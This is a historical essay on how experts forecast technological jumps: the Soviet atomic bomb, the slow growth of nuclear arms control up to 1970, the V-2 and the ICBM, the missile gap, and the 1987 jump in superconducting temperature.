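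On 16 July 1945, less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech in Leicester, the project tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert under the code name Trinity. It exploded with the force of about 20 kilotons of TNT. Bainbridge, who had heard Rutherford complain about Szilard in a Cambridge corridor, directed the test. Three weeks later an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima.

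## How long the American nuclear monopoly would last, and how slowly controls came, 1945–1970

After Hiroshima, people disagreed about how long the United States would be the only country with an atomic bomb. The answer determined how urgently American leaders needed to negotiate international control. They could take their time if the monopoly was going to last twenty years, but if it was going to last four, they had to negotiate at once with a rival that was already working on its own bomb.

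### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The Franck Report (1945) estimated that other nations might need three or four years after the first demonstration to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. A committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago addressed the report to the Secretary of War in June, before the first test. The physicist James Franck chaired the committee, and Leo Szilard was a member.

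General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, disagreed. In November 1945 he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that a nation working in complete secrecy would probably need 15 to 20 years, more likely 20. If it worked openly, with a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, it would need five to seven. When the chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, asked whether this was a pure guess, Groves agreed that it was a guess, but said that nobody had a better basis for making one and that the true figure might be 40 or 50 years.

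Irving Langmuir of General Electric told the same committee that the Russians would have their first bombs in about three years, according to the newspaper report *Atomic Race*. In 1946 the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe contributed to *One World or None*, a book of warnings by scientists. They believed that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years and that there was no essential secret to steal, according to Time's *World War III Preview*.

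The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its immediate predecessor were responsible for the official estimate. In October 1946 their analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman in the agency's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that mid-1950 was the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. The intelligence branches of the State Department, army and air force agreed, as did the Atomic Energy Commission.

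The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after Trinity.

| Forecast | When made | Date it implies | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | mid-1948 to mid-1949 | up to a year early |
| Groves, for a nation in secrecy | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Groves, for a nation with much help | November 1945 | 1950 to 1952 | 1 to 3 years late |
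| Langmuir | late 1945 | late 1948 | about 9 months early |
| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | about 1951 | about 2 years late |
| CIA, most probable date | July 1948 | mid-1953 | nearly 4 years late |

The table makes scientists as a group look more accurate than they were. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which draws on Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn*, reports that many scientists expected a Soviet bomb in 1952 and some expected it in 1970. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected it in the mid- to late 1950s. The air force was the only institution to get the date right, but it stood to gain if the threat seemed near, so its success may not be evidence of better analysis.

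### Groves and Soviet industry

Groves doubted that Soviet industry could match the industrial work that had gone into the American bomb. DuPont had used more than 10,000 subcontractors to build the plutonium works at Hanford. Groves thought that at least half of them had needed special know-how, some of which had taken American industry more than 18 months to learn.

American industrialists had encouraged this doubt. Vince Houghton's *Industrial Hubris* (2014) describes what they told Groves and other officials in May and June 1945. A DuPont official recalled that when an ammonia plant was being built in Moscow, Soviet mechanics had let machinery pound itself to pieces. But the industrialists' estimates of how long the Soviets would need varied widely with the process. Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, thought they would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford,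 assuming they had the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought that with captured German scientists the Soviets could have an electromagnetic separation plant fully working in as little as three years. James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, half of it to develop the barriers that separate uranium-235 from uranium-238.

A country that wants a bomb needs only one of these processes, so the fastest feasible one determines how soon it can have a bomb. The Soviet Union made the plutonium for its first bomb in a reactor, as the United States had at Hanford, and Carpenter's estimate of four or five years was about right for the whole project.

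At the hearings, Groves said that the United States, starting from nothing but knowing what it now knew, could build a bomb in about two years. When McMahon asked about building only the best process, Groves said this would take longer, three years or perhaps four, and declined to explain why in public. The Soviets took about four years, close to this estimate for the United States. The eleven or more years that Groves had added for the Soviets came from his opinion of their industry and management.

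That opinion rested on thin evidence. An ammonia plant built in peacetime is a poor guide to a project that a dictator gives first claim on the country's resources, and the same industry had since equipped the army that defeated Germany in the east. Groves also told the senators that he knew of no country pursuing the bomb with anything like American vigour. When he argued that no country was rich enough to attempt the project without straining its economy, McMahon replied that people had once said Hitler could not afford a war. Groves still wondered how nations that claimed to need American money to subsist could attempt it. In fact, Stalin decided in 1945 to push for a bomb.

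Groves lengthened his estimate over time. In 1945 he allowed five to seven years for a country that had exact designs and specifications from the United States. In June 1948 he said in the Saturday Evening Post that the Soviet Union would have needed at least a decade even if it had received complete American blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. Houghton calls his mistake mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had.

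### Uranium ore and the official estimate

The government's analysts also expected a late date, but because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Donald Steury, a member of the CIA's history staff, explains in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) how they came to rely on uranium supply. The analysts were mostly physicists and engineers, several of them from the Manhattan Project, and had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers, but Soviet security made that impossible. It seemed they could still measure the supply of ore, because geologists had surveyed the Soviet Union before the war.

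The United States and Britain had meanwhile set up the Combined Development Trust to buy foreign ore. Groves (1945) reported in a December letter that the Trust's nations controlled 97 percent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. But this figure didn't account for ore that nobody had looked for, an objection Franck's committee had already made. The committee knew that Russia was mining radium, which occurs in uranium ore, and thought it very unlikely that a country with a fifth of the earth's land would have no large deposits. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals. Marginal Revolution gives the Soviet Union 40 percent of the world's known reserves. That is hard to reconcile with Steury's account unless the figure counts low-grade ore, since some Soviet ore was only 1 or 2 percent uranium.

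The analysts received good evidence against their assumption. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a plant there was making very pure metallic calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Pure calcium can extract uranium metal from its compounds, and only nuclear work could use so much of it. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of calcium leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow, and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures.

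Calculations from these shipments suggested that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. This is chemically plausible, since two calcium atoms (combined mass 80) free one uranium atom (mass 238), so 30 tons of calcium could yield at most about 89 tons of uranium. The analysts credited the Soviets with 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains about 436 tons of uranium, enough for seven months at 60 tons a month.

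In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium appeared to be for two large plutonium reactors, but that the known ore could not support such a project. They concluded that the Soviets probably had no more than a very small reactor. They should have doubted the ore figures instead, which only covered what prewar geologists had found. The calcium figures came from a well-placed source, and documents and photographs supported them.

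A year later the agency raised its estimate of Soviet ore. This increased the number of bombs that Hillenkoetter expected the Soviets to have by 1955, but the expected date of the first one did not become earlier. If a shortage of ore had been delaying the project, a higher estimate of ore should have meant an earlier date.

By July 1949 the analysts had firmer information, but some of it misled them. In a State Department cover note to that month's estimate, R. Gordon Arneson wrote that there was definite proof the Soviets were building a large heavy-water industry. Heavy water, like graphite, can slow the neutrons in a reactor. Arneson wrote that reactors relying on heavy water alone could not supply a bomb before mid-1951, and that there were not even low-grade rumours of Soviet graphite pure enough for a reactor. Mid-1950 remained the earliest possible date because a graphite reactor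 was still possible and there were signs of a plutonium extraction plant. The Soviets had in fact used graphite. The estimated Soviet stock of uranium oxide was by then at least 1,325 tons.

William Burr (2009), in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, found that analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb in a paper three days before Truman announced the test. Hillenkoetter later told Congress that he did not think the agency had been taken by surprise, because the error was only a few months. That is true only if the error is measured from the earliest date analysts had thought possible, and even that date was about ten months too late. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written that October, compared the result with the July forecast and credited the Soviet project's top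 priority.

### Espionage and open knowledge

The Soviets also had spies in the Manhattan Project. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Steury notes that the CIA's analysts gave no weight to espionage before the test and still denied in July 1950, six months after Fuchs confessed, that the Soviets had benefited from it.

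Franck's committee may have been right by luck, since its members did not count on spies either. They based their estimate on Russian physicists having understood the principles of a bomb by 1940 and having the experience to retrace the American steps, whatever the Americans concealed. If espionage saved the Soviets as much as three years, they would have tested a bomb in 1952 without it. The committee's estimate would then have been three or four years too early, and Seitz and Bethe's roughly right, but Groves's would still have been at least eight years too late. Espionage therefore explains only a small part of his error.

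Using the bomb also revealed perhaps the most useful fact about it, that it worked. Soviet leaders could invest in it without the doubts that had held up the American project until 1941. Franck's committee foresaw this and gave it as one reason to think carefully before using the bomb on Japan. If rivals had to guess whether the bomb would work, they might enter the race later and with less conviction.

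One part of the American government prepared well for a Soviet test despite the forecasts, by building a detection system that would work whenever the test came. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the army's chief of staff, gave the air force the task of detecting foreign nuclear activity. By the spring of 1949, only months before the test, its aircraft were routinely carrying filters to catch radioactive dust. According to Burr, a flight from Japan to Alaska on 1 September picked up traces of the Soviet explosion. The traces set off the system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused all the earlier ones. Truman announced the test on 23 September, which probably stunned the Soviet leadership.

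### The attempt at control in 1946

The forecasts mattered to diplomacy well before 1949. Groves told the senators in 1945 that the world had at least five to seven years to settle its problems. *Heads Up*, an article in the news magazine Time, predicted that the American advantage would last only two or three years, and observed that the country's bargaining power fell with every month without a binding agreement.

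Any agreement to control nuclear weapons was difficult because the plants that make fuel for power stations can also make the material for bombs. Groves thought making this material was the hardest part of building a bomb, so a country with a peaceful nuclear industry would have most of what it needed for weapons. He also did not see how inspections alone could enforce a ban. Inspectors would have to enter any laboratory or factory in the world, and even private houses, because the theoretical work began on blackboards. If a government turned them away, the United States would have to be ready to start a war, and he did not believe Americans would ever agree to that.

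Franck's committee was more hopeful. It suggested rationing uranium ore so that no country had enough for large-scale production, although this would also prevent nuclear power. Alternatively, an international board could track every pound of uranium, and producers could dilute the pure material to make it useless for bombs. Diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 works until someone separates the two again, but dilution offers no comparable protection for plutonium.

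The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed a better answer to the problem of inspection. It came from a group that advised Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, with David Lilienthal as chairman and Robert Oppenheimer as its most influential scientist. Under their plan, an international authority would own or manage the uranium mines and every plant that could produce bomb material, and nations would keep only the safer work. An inspector who found a national separation plant would not need to guess its purpose, because its existence would be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would alarm the others without gaining a decisive lead.

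Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier chosen by Truman, presented the plan at the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was in place. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing bombs first, then arranging controls later. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council.

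In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the efforts to put nuclear weapons under international control between 1944 and 1951, looking for lessons about governing other dangerous technologies. They find that radical schemes could win broad support, but that this support was often tenuous or cynical. They also think that secrecy played an important and perhaps harmful part, and that policymakers muddled through more than they followed a clear strategy. On their account, the efforts failed partly because of how people handled the problem, and partly because of the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

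The rival view is that no agreement was possible, and the best argument for it is the order in which the two sides would have had to act. Stalin would have had to stop a project that was about three years from success and open a closed country to foreign managers, while the United States kept its bombs until it was satisfied. The United States would not disarm first either, because it could not check what the Soviets were doing. Franck's committee had written that only a lack of mutual trust stood in the way of an agreement, but in 1946 neither government had any means of creating that trust.

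The rival view seems stronger for the Baruch Plan. Better diplomacy might have made the proposal look fairer, but it would still have required Stalin to remain without a bomb. Smaller agreements may still have been possible. A test ban, for example, would have needed no inspectors in Soviet factories once air filters outside the country could detect explosions, although Stalin would have had little reason to accept a ban before the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

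### From 1946 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United Nations set up its commission only six months after Trinity, and a detailed plan for control was published two months later. Institutions with the power to act took much longer to establish.

| Step | Date | Time since Trinity | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal report | March 1946 | 8 months | proposed international ownership |
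| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | 11 months | proposed control with penalties, and failed |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | July 1957 | 12 years | promoted civilian nuclear power and checked against military use |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty in force | October 1963 | 18 years | banned all tests except underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | March 1970 | 24 years 7 months | barred further members from acquiring bombs |

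The response lag depends on what one expects an institution to do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could inspect nuclear plants only where governments had agreed to it, and it had no authority over existing weapons. The test ban ended most of the radioactive fallout from testing, but its members could still develop bombs through underground tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was the first general rule against the spread of nuclear weapons. If the task was to limit that spread, the lag was almost 25 years, during which the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964) also tested bombs. No institution has yet put all nuclear weapons under international control, which was the task Franck's committee had in mind.

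All three later measures required less than Baruch's plan had. They let the nuclear powers keep their bombs, so those governments could accept the measures without trusting one another very much.

### Fewer nuclear states than people feared

Seitz and Bethe's forecast was nearly right for the Soviet Union, but they had applied it to almost any industrial nation, and by 1951 only two countries had the bomb. In 1963, the year of the test ban, President John Kennedy said publicly that he feared there would be many more nuclear powers in the 1970s. By the end of the 1970s only six countries had tested nuclear devices, India being the most recent, and Israel had almost certainly built bombs without announcing a test. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

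The physicists had estimated what a country could do if it tried, which is a good guide only for a country that is certain to try, as the Soviet Union was. West Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden all had the industry to build a bomb and did not, while China, much poorer than any of them, had one by 1964. Both Groves and those who expected the bomb to spread quickly overestimated the importance of industrial capacity. Groves assumed that a backward industry would stop a determined government, and the others assumed that countries able to build a bomb would do so.

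It is harder to say how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty did to keep the number of nuclear states low. Several governments might have decided against the bomb anyway, because it was expensive or because they relied on American protection. But fear of a world full of nuclear powers was also a reason for negotiating the treaty, so the warnings may have helped to prevent the spread they predicted. The low number of nuclear states is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement in the 1960s than the Soviet test was of bad judgement in the 1940s.

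## Long-range missiles, 1943–1961

In 1945 only a bomber could deliver an atomic bomb. A bomber takes hours to reach a distant target, where defenders can shoot at it. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts along an arc, like a shell from a gun. It arrives in minutes, and in 1945 nobody could stop one in flight. Germany had already flown the first long-range ballistic missile, the V-2, when Winston Churchill's scientific adviser argued that it was probably a hoax.

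### The British dispute of 1943

The German army had worked on liquid-fuelled rockets since the early 1930s. On 3 October 1942 one flew about 120 miles from the research station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, and reached roughly 3,300 miles an hour. The British knew almost nothing about this. In 1939 they had received an anonymous letter about rocket experiments and Peenemünde, but it covered so many secret projects that they doubted the writer's good faith. Agents began to report rocket trials only at the end of 1942, according to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history of home defence.

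In April 1943 the government asked Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, to find out whether the rocket existed. By May he was sure enough to recommend counter-measures. In June reconnaissance aircraft photographed objects at Peenemünde that looked like rockets about 38 feet long, and Sandys estimated from their apparent size that each weighed 60 to 100 tons.

Lord Cherwell, Churchill's adviser, did not believe in such a weapon. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, he reasoned that the rocket would need enormous thrust to take off, which only an enormous charge of solid fuel could supply. It would therefore have to be very large, and it would need a gun or ramp too conspicuous to hide.

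British experts went wrong about the fuel. They mostly assumed that the Germans were using cordite, a solid propellant. Solid fuel burns inside its own container, so the whole container has to withstand the pressure of the burning gas, which makes it heavy. The V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. A pump forced the two liquids from light tanks into a combustion chamber, so only the chamber had to be strong.

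This saving in weight has a large effect on range. If one ignores gravity and air resistance, a rocket's final speed is

v = u × ln(m₀/m₁),

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's weight with fuel and m₁ is its weight without. A V-2 weighed nearly 13 tons at launch, and about nine of those tons were alcohol and oxygen. The ratio is therefore 13/4, and its natural logarithm is 1.18. Suppose that a heavy casing had left room for fuel to make up only a third of the weight. The ratio would then be 1.5 and the logarithm 0.41. With the same exhaust speed, that rocket would reach about a third of the V-2's speed. Range increases with the square of speed, so it would fly only about an eighth as far.

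Ministers heard both sides on 29 June. Cherwell thought the Germans were unlikely to work on anything so unwieldy. He suspected that they had left the objects in plain view to distract from a real project, possibly a flying bomb. (The Germans were developing one, the V-1, at Peenemünde.) Sandys answered that nobody would stage a hoax whose most likely result was a heavy raid on a valuable research station.

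R. V. Jones, the physicist who handled scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, agreed with Sandys. He did not need to know how the rocket worked to conclude that it existed, because agents, prisoners of war and photographs all pointed to it. An Air Ministry intelligence report of 26 June, reprinted in GHDI's *Miracle Weapons* (1943), judged the evidence beyond any doubt of "planting". Another GHDI extract shows that the analysts also understood how far the rocket's development had progressed. They thought that the Germans still had trouble controlling it in flight, that the engineers would probably prefer to wait until at least 1944, and that production was small.

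The ministers sided with Sandys, and on the night of 17 August Bomber Command sent 597 aircraft to attack Peenemünde. Nobody in London had yet solved the fuel problem. In *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development* (1943), dated nine days after the raid, Sandys thought a range of 200 miles quite possible if the Germans had a new fuel of very high energy. They did not need one, because their rocket burned alcohol, which holds less energy per pound than petrol.

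I. Lubbock, a British fuel expert, supplied the answer. He visited the United States that summer and learned about pumps that fed liquid fuel to a rocket. Within days of his return he produced a tentative design for a liquid-fuelled rocket of the size in the photographs. Ten members of a committee of eleven then agreed that such a rocket could carry a warhead of one to five tons for 200 miles. Robert Goddard, an American, had already launched a rocket on petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926 and published a paper on liquid propellants in 1936.

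In October Cherwell still expected the rocket to turn out to be "a mare's nest". His opponents still maintained that it weighed about 60 tons, and he was right to doubt that version, which did not exist. The argument had centred on the weight of the warhead, not on the range, according to *Eighty years ago this week German secret weapons embarrass the British government* (Phillips, 2024). Like Simon Newcomb on flight, Cherwell found good objections to one design and mistakenly treated them as objections to every design.

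### The attacks on London

Jones settled the question of weight in August 1944, using captured documents and evidence that a leader of the Polish underground had brought to London. The wreckage of a test rocket that had landed in Sweden soon confirmed his figures, according to *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the official history.

| Estimate | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|
| War Office, April 1943 | about 9½ tons | 1¼ tons |
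| Sandys, May 1943 | 70 tons | up to 10 tons |
| Sandys, June 1943 | 60 to 100 tons | 2 to 8 tons of explosive |
| Jones, August 1944 | about 12 tons | about 1 ton |
| Actual V-2 | nearly 13 tons | just under 1 ton |

The War Office's estimate was close partly by luck, since its experts had apparently assumed solid fuel and expected a launcher about a hundred yards long. The estimated weight rose to 70 tons in May, when Sandys relied on prisoners' statements and scientific calculations. The error remained after the June photographs because nobody in London knew what propelled the rocket.

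Officials then became too confident that the danger had passed. On 6 September 1944 the Vice-Chiefs of Staff decided that London no longer needed to expect rockets, because Allied armies were overrunning northern France and Belgium. An intelligence officer at the air defence headquarters pointed out that, given its known range, the rocket could still reach London from western Holland. *Lost In Space*, an article in a Royal Air Force journal, recounts that Sandys nevertheless announced on the evening of 7 September that the Battle of London was over. On 8 September a V-2 fired from the outskirts of The Hague hit Chiswick, in west London, and killed three people. The government at first blamed a gas main. Phillips attributes the news blackout mainly to embarrassment over Sandys's announcement.

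V-2s killed about 2,700 people in Britain over the next six and a half months, far fewer than the government had feared in 1943, when officials calculated that one rocket with a ten-ton warhead might kill 600. The 1,054 rockets that fell on land killed between two and three people each on average, though one in New Cross Road killed 160.

*The Long-Range Rocket Offensive*, an appendix to the official history, shows that the weapon was inaccurate. By its partly estimated figures, the Germans aimed 1,359 rockets at London, but only 517 (38 percent) fell in the London civil defence region. Each warhead held about 1,650 pounds of explosive, so all the rockets that fell on British soil delivered less than 900 tons in total.

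### Vannevar Bush's case against the ICBM

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) would have to fly about 5,000 miles, some 25 times as far as a V-2. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American war research, was the best-known critic of the idea. On 3 December 1945 he told a Senate committee that even a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". Christopher Gainor quotes the testimony in his doctoral thesis, *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (2011).

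Bush gave his reasons most fully in his 1949 book, *Modern Arms and Free Men*. He thought the V-2, with a range of 200 miles and a one-ton payload, was already near the limit for a single-stage rocket with chemical fuel. Greater range would require a smaller payload, a larger rocket or more stages, all at great cost. He also doubted that such a missile could land close to a distant target.

Bush's strongest evidence was about cost. He argued that Germany would have lost more in war effort by destroying a square mile of London with V-2s than Britain would have spent on rebuilding it. The V-2's one-ton warhead was negligible beside air raids that dropped ten thousand tons, and the whole V-2 campaign against Britain delivered less than a tenth as much explosive as one such raid. Bush accepted that missiles might eventually carry atomic bombs, but he thought nobody would trust one to a "highly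 complex and possibly erratic carrier" while the bombs were scarce and expensive.

This argument was sound for the weapons of 1945. If a missile's aim is off by a fixed angle, its error grows in proportion to its range. A rocket that misses by five miles at a range of 200 miles would miss by 125 miles at a range of 5,000. An early atomic bomb destroyed most buildings within about a mile, so it would have been wasted on such a missile.

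Others were more hopeful. On 10 August 1945, four days after Hiroshima, an official committee on guided missiles suggested considering them as carriers for atomic bombs. The physicists Leo Szilard and Philip Morrison and the chemist Harold Urey spoke favourably of the idea at the same Senate hearings. The air force's scientific adviser, Theodore von Kármán, included a figure of a 6,000-mile rocket in his report *Where We Stand*. Perhaps the most useful forecast came from Lawrence Hafstad, who directed missile research at Johns Hopkins University and warned in 1946 that guided missiles would take a long time because they depended on many separate advances.

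The first successful ICBM test came less than twelve years after Bush's testimony, which could just about count as his "many years". His error was to claim in 1949 that long-range missiles would "never stand the test of cost analysis". The claim was wrong because he had estimated their cost on the assumption that they would carry the warheads of 1949.

Bush could also act on his opinion, because he headed the boards that coordinated military research. In 1948 he advised the Secretary of Defense that long-range strategic missiles would be a waste. The air force's long-range rocket test programme, MX-774, ended in 1949 after three launches. But Gainor points out that money was so short that Bush probably had to do little more than state his criticisms. He did not oppose new technology in general. He had higher hopes for the ramjet, an engine that takes its oxygen from the air, but it disappointed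 him. Many other experts expected nuclear-powered missiles, which never arrived.

### Thermonuclear warheads and the Teapot Committee

A thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bomb uses a fission bomb to start the fusion of hydrogen isotopes and typically releases hundreds of times as much energy. The first American device, tested in 1952, was the size of a small building. By early 1954 designers could expect much smaller ones.

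The lower weight removed Bush's objection about payload. A rocket's final speed depends on the ratio of its full weight to its empty weight, so a designer who halves the weight of the warhead can halve the weight of everything else and still reach the same speed. Lighter warheads therefore brought the missile down to a practical size.

The warhead's greater power also reduced the need for accuracy. The radius within which a bomb's blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of its energy.

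| Energy compared with an early fission bomb | Radius of destruction | Area of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 100 times | 4.6 times | 22 times |
| 500 times | 7.9 times | 63 times |

A bomb with 500 times the energy could therefore miss by about eight miles and do as much damage to its target as an early atomic bomb that missed by one mile. The V-2's guidance would still have been too crude, and in the example of a 125-mile miss it would have had to improve more than tenfold. But engineers could now aim for an accuracy of a few miles instead of a fraction of a mile. The cost of a missile was also easier to justify, because a single one could destroy a large part of a city.

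In late 1953 Trevor Gardner, a civilian official in the air force, asked the mathematician John von Neumann to lead a review of long-range missiles. Von Neumann's group, code-named the Teapot Committee, reported in February 1954. It recommended urgently building Atlas, the air force's planned ICBM, and relaxing its requirements to take advantage of the new warheads. In March the air force gave Atlas a high priority.

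Historians disagree about whether this correction came late. Edmund Beard argued in 1976 that the United States could have had an ICBM considerably earlier. He and Robert Perry blamed the delay on air force officers' attachment to piloted aircraft. Beard also thought the Soviet Union had a head start because it had begun work on its ICBM in 1946. Gainor replies that early atomic bombs were too weak to make up for the inaccuracy of the missiles of the time, and that both countries began their actual ICBM programmes in the spring of 1954.

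Gainor's explanation fits the timing better, since the air force moved as soon as light, powerful warheads were expected. But the Eisenhower administration had also just replaced the old research boards, so the timing alone does not show how much the new management contributed. Officers who preferred bombers also had less reason to fund the guidance and engine research that might have sped up a later programme.

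### The R-7, Sputnik and the American response

The Soviet Union made the first successful ICBM test in August 1957 with the R-7 rocket. On 4 October another R-7 put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The American Atlas missile also made its first flight in 1957, so the two countries' missile programmes were closer than they appeared after Sputnik.

Soviet engineers had designed the R-7 to carry a much larger payload than Atlas could. This made it a poor missile, because it was harder and more expensive to launch, but it was far better at lifting things into space. The Soviet lead in space came partly from this greater lifting capacity.

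Sputnik alarmed the American public, and the government quickly created new institutions. The Defense Department established the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958, four months after the launch, to run ambitious military research, which at first included space. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened that October, just under a year after the launch, and took over an older civilian agency for aeronautics.

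The air force, not these agencies, produced the American ICBM, and had been building it urgently for three and a half years before Sputnik. The agencies also could not protect anyone from a Soviet ICBM. Both sides spent huge sums on missile defence, but Gainor wrote in 2011 that no effective American system was in sight.

### Why the jump in speed was so large

Before the R-7, aeroplanes were the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* (2020) gives the record as 288 knots, set by a Lockheed Constellation in 1945. The R-7 reached perhaps 10,000 knots. According to Grace's rough calculation, this cut the Moscow to New York journey from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes.

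AI Impacts estimates that the jump equalled about 500 years of earlier progress, though it is unsure of the R-7's speed. Its figures imply that the record had been rising by about 18 knots a year. At 5,000 knots, the lowest speed it considers likely, the jump would still equal about 250 years of progress. As with explosives, the choice of curve affects the estimate more than the uncertainty about speed does. An exponential curve through only the records of 1919 (106 knots) and 1945 gives a jump of about 80 years even at 10,000 knots, which would be a moderate discontinuity.

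Some of this jump was forced by physics. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must already be moving fast enough to coast to the target. On a flat earth without air, the best launch angle is 45 degrees, and the horizontal speed needed for a range R is

√(gR/2),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

| Range | Horizontal speed needed | Compared with the 1945 aeroplane |
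|---|---|---|
| 200 miles | 2,400 knots | 8 times |
| 800 miles | 4,900 knots | 17 times |
| 1,600 miles | 6,900 knots | 24 times |

The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 1,600 miles. A ballistic missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cover that distance, and a slower one would fall into the sea. The first missile to cross would therefore break the old speed record for the crossing by a factor of 24. The same threshold effect put aeroplanes ahead of ships in 1919.

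Grace observes that the jump was not inevitable. If aeroplanes had improved as fast as rockets, they might have reached similar speeds first. But anyone who compared the two trends could have predicted the jump. The V-2 that flew in October 1942 was about ten times as fast as the Constellation of 1945 and lacked only range. The size of the jump was therefore much easier to forecast than its date, which depended on engines, guidance and, above all, the weight of the warhead.

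### The missile gap

After Sputnik, many Americans went from underestimating long-range missiles to overestimating how many the Soviet Union had. Politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead in ICBMs. Gainor attributes the belief to Soviet secrecy and to boasting that successes in space made credible. Soviet leaders worked hard to suggest that a rocket able to launch satellites was also ready for war. The alarm led the United States to spend more on missiles and nuclear weapons, and John Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

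A satellite launch was good evidence that the Soviet Union could send a heavy load across an ocean, but it revealed little about how many missiles the country had ready to fire. That number depended on factories, launch sites and cost, and the R-7 was so cumbersome that building many made little sense. Forecasters who assumed that the Soviets would build as many as they could made the same mistake as those who had expected every industrial country to build an atomic bomb.

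Secrecy had made the size of the Soviet ICBM force hard to establish, but in August 1960 an American reconnaissance satellite returned its first photographs of Soviet territory. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and by the autumn of 1961, when he was president, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet force was far smaller than forecast. The United States had been ahead in deploying ICBMs all along.

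## Superconductors and solar panels: a jump with small effects and a smooth trend with large ones

The atomic bomb and the long-range missile were large technical jumps that mattered almost at once, because governments would pay nearly any price for them. Most technologies have to win buyers who compare them with what they already use, so the size of a jump is a poor guide to its importance. In 1987 physicists found a material that raised the record temperature for superconductivity by as much as about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Nearly forty years later, few people have used anything that contains it. Solar panels became cheaper year after year without any such jump, and by 2025 they generated more than ten times as much electricity as a leading forecasting body had projected in 2010 for that year.

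### The supposed ceiling at 30 kelvin

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, so a current in a closed loop can flow indefinitely without a battery. The resistance disappears only below a critical temperature, which differs between materials. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911, in mercury cooled to about 4 kelvin. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, −273 °C, and room temperature is about 293 K.

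Over the next 75 years physicists raised the record to only 23 K, and they thought a theory from 1957 explained why. In that theory, by John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, an electron moving through a cold crystal slightly distorts the lattice of atoms, and the distortion attracts a second electron. The two form a pair, and such pairs can flow without resistance, but heat breaks them up. From estimates of how strong the attraction could be, many physicists concluded that superconductivity would not occur above about 30 K.

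AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* says only that theory "apparently" predicted this limit. The caution is justified, because the limit depended on estimates about real materials, not just on the theory. It was too low even for materials that the theory describes well, since magnesium diboride, whose electrons pair in this way, was found in 2001 to superconduct at 39 K.

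In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found superconductivity above the ceiling, at 35 K, in a compound of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. They had searched among ceramic oxides, an unlikely place because most ceramics hardly conduct electricity. Early in 1987 groups led by Paul Chu and Maw-Kuen Wu replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 K. Physicists still disagree about how electrons pair in the new compound, called YBCO.

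From 1911 to 1986, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 K a year. AI Impacts therefore equates the gain of 58 K in a single year with 140 years of earlier progress, and Grace lists it among the ten large robust discontinuities.

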